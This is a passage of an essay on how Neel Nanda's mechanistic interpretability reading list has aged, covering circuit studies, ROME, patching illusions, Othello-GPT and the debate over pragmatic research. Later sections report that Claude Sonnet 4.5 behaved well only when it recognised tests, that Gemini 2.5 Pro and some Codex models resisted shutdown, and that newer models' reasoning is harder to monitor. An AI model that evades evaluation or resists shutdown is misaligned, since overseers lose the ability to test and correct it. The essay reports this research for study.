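The best-known use of patching is Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get it is to find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

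Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using a variant called path patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records "John" at the position just after its first appearance |
| Induction | Uses that record to detect that "John" is repeated |
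| Duplicate token | Detects the repetition by attending straight to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the regular name movers are switched off |

The 2022 list describes a 28-head circuit, and so does an earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The full paper counts 26.

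To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average taken from similar sentences about unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts the model uses. When they switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

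They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares how much performance drops. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the drops should be equal. They were when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between the two, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, also matched the full circuit on the first test, so that test is a weak guide to whether an explanation is complete.

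The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

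In 2022 Nanda called this paper the most detailed case he knew of where researchers "actually have a circuit". He recommended it because it shows how researchers can fool themselves and then correct the mistake. By 2024 he suspected that its authors had optimised it for acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found the material on completeness not very interesting. He now suggests learning the method from a tutorial, and would probably patch between pairs of prompts instead of using averages. That is sensible advice for learning the technique, but a newcomer who skips the rest of the paper should still read the completeness test, because it is the paper's clearest evidence of how much a convincing circuit can miss.

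### From GPT-2 Small to Chinchilla

GPT-2 Small has about 117 million parameters, so finding the circuit in it didn't show whether the approach would work on a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried it on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger. Nanda was a co-author, though his entry on the paper doesn't mention this. The team studied only the last step of answering multiple-choice questions, in which the model turns its knowledge of the right answer into the letter A, B, C or D. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

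The researchers found that 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), under 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it.

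Explaining how these heads recognise the right letter was harder. The researchers could compress the information the heads match on to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that it encoded something like "second item in the list". If so, the compressed version should work just as well when the options are labelled with random letters. It recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what it encodes is specific to A, B, C and D.

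Nanda concludes that the method scales but is "slow and painful". He mentions heads that move the correct answer's label to the end of the prompt only when that label is C. The study supports his claim that the method scales for locating components, but it gives less reason for optimism about understanding them, because the explanation started to fail when the labels changed.

### What was wrong with ROME

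Nanda thinks researchers need practice in spotting elegant results that are wrong, and his section on back-and-forths gives them that practice. His first example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's name, and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP layers contributed much more than attention at that position, so they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject.

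ROME then rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix, W, in one of these layers. If k is the vector that the layer computes for "Eiffel Tower", the method searches for an output v that makes the model say "Rome", and sets

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying this out gives W′k = v, so the layer now outputs v for the Eiffel Tower. The matrix C describes the vectors the layer usually receives, and including it reduces the edit's effect on other facts. The edited model's other answers about the tower also changed to fit its new location, so the method seemed to have found and altered the stored fact.

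In the 2024 list, Nanda asks readers to spot the flaw and hides his answer in rot13, a simple code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. His answer is that ROME inserts facts rather than editing them. A true edit would delete the old fact, but the search for v rewards only making the model output "Rome" without otherwise changing its predictions about what the tower is. The easiest solution may be to add a new fact with a strong enough signal to override the old one. In that case almost any layer would do, since the layer only has to detect the tower and strongly boost "Rome". Nanda also suspects that the edit makes later attention heads attend more strongly to the tower.

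In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits succeed best in the layers that patching identifies, as they should if ROME changes a fact where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer they tested except the last.

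Nanda finds this unsurprising given his diagnosis, but another result from Hase and colleagues fits it less well. They also tried edits with other goals, including one that only had to erase a fact. If the only problem were that ROME never deletes anything, patching should predict how well erasing works. But patching helped predict success for only one kind of edit, which had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more. This doesn't refute Nanda, since an erasing edit might also work by overriding the fact instead of deleting it, but it suggests more broadly that the place where a patch restores a fact need not be the best place to change it.

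*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) found the side effects that an edit would produce if it made a fact so strong that it affected unrelated answers. After a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in" with "Rome". Existing tests had missed such errors, and on the paper's stricter benchmark, recent editing methods did poorly at preserving unrelated answers.

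Measuring this remains difficult. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that only about 33% of the reference answers in one widely used test matched Llama 3 8B's answers before any edit. A method can therefore score lower because of answers that already differed from the reference before the edit.

The patching in the ROME paper has lasted better than the editing. In his 2022 list, Nanda already told readers to study the patching and skim the editing, and he still credits the patching with influencing the field. But researchers have mostly stopped using ROME's method of corrupting prompts with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than ROME used.

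### Directions that only seem to matter

Patching a whole component is too crude for a feature spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search, also on the list, uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output when patched. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that such a direction can be an illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every prompt. The second is disconnected, meaning it varies between prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The activation is (0, 1) on prompt A and (0, −1) on prompt B. Patching the whole activation from A into B gives (0, 1), and since the first coordinate is still 0, the output doesn't change.

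A patch along only the diagonal direction (1, 1) must raise B's coordinate sum from −1 to 1, the sum on A, by adding 1 to each coordinate. This turns (0, −1) into (1, 0). The patch activates the dormant coordinate and changes the output, although the model never uses this route on either prompt. Nanda reports that both ingredients are everywhere in real models, and that the illusion arises in practice especially when researchers search inside layers rather than in the residual stream. He also connects it to ROME, because the same argument implies that MLP layers before the heads that retrieve a fact will contain such directions.

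Atticus Geiger, who developed distributed alignment search, and several colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also count intuitively good explanations as illusions. They also argued that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and his co-authors had trained and evaluated their directions. Researchers can still disagree about how common the problem is, but not about the arithmetic behind it. A researcher who finds an effective direction can at least check whether patching the whole component has a similar effect.

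### Mine or theirs

Nanda's other main exchange is about what a model represents. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, while non-linear probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. Changing the represented board changed the moves the model predicted, so the model was evidently using a board, though it didn't seem to encode it linearly.

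Nanda found that the model records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the probes had been trained to detect its colour. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece's colour is then s × t, with 1 meaning black. A non-linear probe can recover the colour, but a linear probe can't, because it can add s and t but not multiply them. When Nanda trained linear probes to detect "mine", "theirs" and "empty", they did about as well as the non-linear probes had. He could also change the model's representation of the board just by adding vectors.

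Nanda regards this as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode features as directions, because the first paper had looked like a serious attempt to disprove it. The result shows that a failed linear probe does not prove that a representation is non-linear. But if researchers can always blame a failure on the wrong labels, no probe could count against the hypothesis. Nanda's case is convincing because he named the right labels and then showed that changing the features they described changed the model's moves, though his evidence comes from only one small model of one game.

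### After the circuit

Patching remains a standard tool. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* calls it the main causal technique. Researchers also still use the indirect object task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study GPT-2 Small's mistakes, partly because there was a known circuit for comparison.

Nanda wrote in 2024 that finding circuits like this had been very popular in 2023 but had since gone somewhat out of fashion, and that he saw little value in more manual studies of small models. Automated methods can now find the important components efficiently, but the Chinchilla study showed that much remains to be explained once they are found. A circuit made of whole heads and layers shows where information travels, but often not what the information is. It also applies only to the prompts that the researchers tested. Nanda wanted circuits built from learned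 features, work on larger models and real tasks, and automated ways of finding out what each part means.

One entry on the 2024 list pointed towards the first of these. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few readable features. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers used a version of this idea to build attribution graphs. They replaced a model's MLP layers with learned features, then graphed how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer for a single prompt. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

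The graph labels the intermediate step, whereas identifying what each head did in the indirect object circuit took separate experiments. However, the graph describes a substitute for the model, with error terms where the substitute differs from the model. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original graphs also took the attention weights as given, so they could show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit, that would leave out the work of the S-inhibition heads, which make the model choose Mary over John.

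## How newcomers use the list and how it has aged

Nanda's 2022 "barebones guide" set out the mathematics, coding and machine learning that people need before starting in the field, then referred them to the list. Working through the list's four priority levels was close to taking a course. Nanda has since made reading a much smaller part of his advice.

### One month for the basics

In September 2025 Nanda published a longer, three-stage guide to becoming a researcher in the field. The first stage lasts at most a month and covers linear algebra, coding a small transformer from scratch, the main techniques and some of the literature. Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They might repeat a published result on a newer model, or try to extract a secret word from a model trained to hide it. In the last stage they work in sprints of one or two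 weeks, and after each sprint they drop the project unless it is going very well.

Nanda chose this order because some skills give much faster feedback than others. A beginner finds out within minutes whether an experiment runs, but may need months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. He therefore tells beginners to borrow their first ideas from existing papers or a mentor.

The list comes up in the first stage, as one way into the literature. Nanda repeats its advice to skim first and read only a few papers properly, which he calls a barbell strategy, and adds that a chatbot can help choose them. He says everyone should read at least one paper closely enough to explain why its authors took on the problem. He warns that academics in particular often spend months reading papers before writing any code.

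Nanda would rather newcomers spent the time on ARENA, a set of coding tutorials in AI safety research. He marks the first three sections of its introductory interpretability chapter as essential and recommends the material on activation patching. Learners only need to be able to use an SAE that someone else has trained.

One of the guide's exercises shows what coding adds to reading. The learner gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model such as GPT-2 Small on them, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. If h_i and s_i are the activations for the happy and sad prompts, the steering vector is

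v = (1/32) Σ h_i − (1/32) Σ s_i

The learner adds the steering vector v to the residual stream while the model generates text, then has another model rate how happy the output seems. If the score doesn't rise, the problem may be in the prompts, the choice of layer or the code, and the learner has to find out which, something that reading about steering doesn't require.

Readers choose what interests them from the list and get exercises and feedback elsewhere. Nanda suggests giving a chatbot the text of *A Mathematical Framework* and asking it for exercises, or explaining a technique to it and asking for criticism. Because chatbots tend to flatter, he advises pretending that someone else wrote the explanation.

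A reader of the guide asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda thought most people would learn more about whether the field suited them from a weekend project than from a lot of reading and thinking. The reader admitted to following links from one piece of advice to the next and getting much less done, a habit that a list of 41 entries could easily encourage.

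### Who has learned from it

About a year and a half after writing the first version, Nanda thought it had been useful to a lot of people, and that it had probably taken him five to ten hours. He had sent many people to it himself, but he could only "imagine" that many other newcomers had read it. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025, and the list's possible audience also includes students and hobbyists.

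There is some evidence that people use the list outside Nanda's own teaching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites it, and one reader of the 2024 list thanked him for clearing up a lot of confusion about the techniques. This evidence doesn't show how many people have read the list, and it shows little about what they learned.

Another reader wondered in a comment whether activation patching might one day replace SAEs, which suggests that summaries can leave unclear what each method is for. The two do different jobs, and researchers can combine them by patching the features that an SAE finds. The reader would probably have learned this by spending an afternoon coding both.

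The best results Nanda reports come from the MATS mentoring programme, where he says people entirely new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But they were selected for the programme and then met weekly with an experienced researcher, and he was surprised by how much the meetings helped. Their success is therefore better evidence for mentoring than for any reading list. The list is clearly a common place to start reading, but no one has shown that it serves as the field's curriculum.

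### The surveys as an alternative

Readers who want fuller coverage can use a survey. For the main techniques, Nanda recommends a long primer by Javier Ferrando and colleagues. He suggests consulting it as a reference or giving it to a chatbot, and doesn't think reading all of it should be a priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, is more recent than the list and appeared in a journal in September 2025. Nanda, who co-wrote it, considers it a good way to see what is out there, but warns that opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and advises readers not to defer to it too much.

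A survey is more likely to include work that Nanda missed, such as the work on provable explanations that Jason Gross had to point out to him. *Open Problems* also focuses on what the field can't yet do, which a list of favourite papers covers only in passing. But surveys rarely tell readers, as Nanda does, to skip a well-known paper or to read only two sections of it.

The list's summaries were one of its main uses in 2022, but chatbots have made them less valuable, and Nanda now tells newcomers to use chatbots to summarise papers. His judgement of which results to distrust is harder to replace because it comes from years of research.

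### What Nanda calls fads

In his retrospective, Nanda wrote that the 2022 list "direly needs an update" because the field and his own views had changed. He thought that even a year of use had justified the work. The 2024 version is now more than two years old, and no third version seems to have followed. He still refers readers to the 2024 version in his 2025 guide, where he labels it "as of mid 2024".

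The same guide contains a warning about fads, meaning lines of research that become popular for a year or so, run into their limits, and still attract newcomers after experienced researchers have left. Nanda names three:

- **Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.** His example is his own grokking work. He thinks the field has established that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real ones.
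- **Circuits made of whole heads and layers.** The indirect object study is his example. He still values the techniques, but once researchers had found the components responsible for a task, there was often no obvious next step, because a head or layer rarely has one clear meaning. He now expects a circuit to reveal something deeper about the model.
- **Small improvements to SAEs.** He includes papers of his own among those he criticises for refining the method slightly or trying it on one more task. He exempts attempts to fix its basic limitations and projects that use SAEs to investigate something strange.

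These verdicts apply to research projects, and a paper can still be worth reading after its topic has stopped being a good one to work on. But the verdicts cover much of the 2024 list, so someone who used it to find promising projects would often choose badly. The sections on SAEs and narrow circuits together hold 11 of the 26 main entries, and the grokking paper is in the bonus section.

Nanda would rather see newcomers test methods on practical tasks and study behaviour that matters for safety. One of his favourite examples is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and other teams compete to discover it. If interpretability works, teams that use it should win. In the study he cites, those teams came first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals came second. He admits the result is ambiguous, but he likes the test because a method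 can fail it.

### The case for pragmatism

Nanda and seven colleagues made the fuller argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

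The researchers only partly understood the model, but they had made a failed test more informative. Nanda and his co-authors want more research to start from tasks like this, which they call proxy tasks because they stand in for the real goal. That goal usually involves future models that nobody can study yet. A proxy can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. In the Sonnet case, researchers also had to check that the vector had removed the model's awareness of being tested rather than just disrupted its behaviour.

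The change came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 reducing the error in SAE reconstructions without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, even when the results were disappointing.

They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they never needed to look inside the model. The explanation may not cover every case, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

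The list's older experiments fare poorly by this standard. Nanda and his co-authors don't count toy models or GPT-2 Small among the settings where open-ended exploration is likely to be productive, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks of those models. Projects on them need an unusually convincing link to a larger goal.

### The case for curiosity

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision*, one critic argued that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within the ten years or so that the DeepMind team allows for results. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, so people who believe such work can reduce the risks from AI should generally favour it. The critic accepted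 that it might help, but thought that relying on it without a deeper understanding meant relying on luck. The Sonnet result shows that researchers can do useful work on a current model with little understanding of it, but not whether that will be enough for much more capable models.

The post concedes that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and says that its authors' team disagrees about how much of this research to do. It argues that too many people already choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field should probably do something more practical. This argument weakens as more people take the advice. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The estimate is rough, and the category is broad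 enough that the names listed include the philosopher David Chalmers.

According to the post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and his team often follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. So the pragmatists' leading example came from a team that plans its work less than they recommend. They think the team's record justifies this freedom, but don't expect most readers to be in the same position. A deadline and a test seem sensible for beginners, who have no such record.

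The best-known reply is *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), adapted from a talk at a conference workshop. Bau, whose group wrote the ROME paper, compared the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen there made spectacles, which were extremely useful. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a better telescope, impressed the Senate by spotting distant ships, and then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because for the first time people have a second example of thinking, one they can take apart.

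A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to learn something about the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revision brings him closer to Nanda, who also wants curiosity to have some direction, though Bau would not require a practical result. The analogy is also weak because one famous success doesn't show how often such curiosity leads nowhere. Still, Bau's position gives a reader with scientific aims a reason to study papers that don't fit Nanda's current priorities. Bau lists the ROME paper among his lab's work on fundamental questions, whereas Nanda recommends studying it closely only to find its flaw.

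A commenter also objected to the choice of models, arguing that future systems will know much more about their situation and may actively work against their overseers, so researchers can learn more from models deliberately given these traits than from ordinary current ones. The reply was that artificial models are good for testing a specific prediction but poor for exploring in the hope of a discovery. The commenter largely accepted this distinction.

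### Anthropic's change and the skills that remain useful

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on real systems, have made the second task more pressing. The team also continues some basic research into how models think and generalise.

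One of Lindsey's reasons limits the DeepMind team's advice to begin with simple methods. The investigation of Gemini worked because the model's confusion was visible in the text it wrote. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will more often have to look at activations, and the techniques on Nanda's list will become more useful even where the original experiments are out of date.

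The table sets each section of the 2024 list against Nanda's later advice.

| Section of the 2024 list | What Nanda has advised since |
|---|---|
| Foundational work | Use *A Mathematical Framework* to practise reasoning about transformers |
| Superposition | A reasonable topic for people who expect future AI to have a different design |
| Sparse autoencoders | Learn to use one, especially for exploring the unknown |
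| Activation patching | Essential, and learners should be able to code it themselves |
| Narrow circuits | Worth learning about, but finding another circuit is not enough |
| Paper back-and-forths | Practise looking for flaws in papers, ideally by rerunning the experiments |
| Bonus | Avoid new projects on toy models like the one in the grokking paper |

The entries on patching and the back-and-forths have aged best, because they teach people how to test an explanation, whatever model they study. The advice on superposition is less secure now that the 2026 work on readable neurons has reopened the question of how much superposition occurs in MLP layers.

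The 2024 list has no section on linear probes, which Nanda now counts among the essential techniques and calls a highly competitive way to monitor models for misuse with little compute. The list also predates reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Most of its circuit studies explain how a model produces a single token, but a reasoning model may produce thousands, each partly by chance and each affecting the ones that follow. To study these models, Nanda and his collaborators have deleted a sentence from the written reasoning, let the model continue from that point, and checked whether its answer changed. The method resembles activation patching, but it changes the text instead of the activations.
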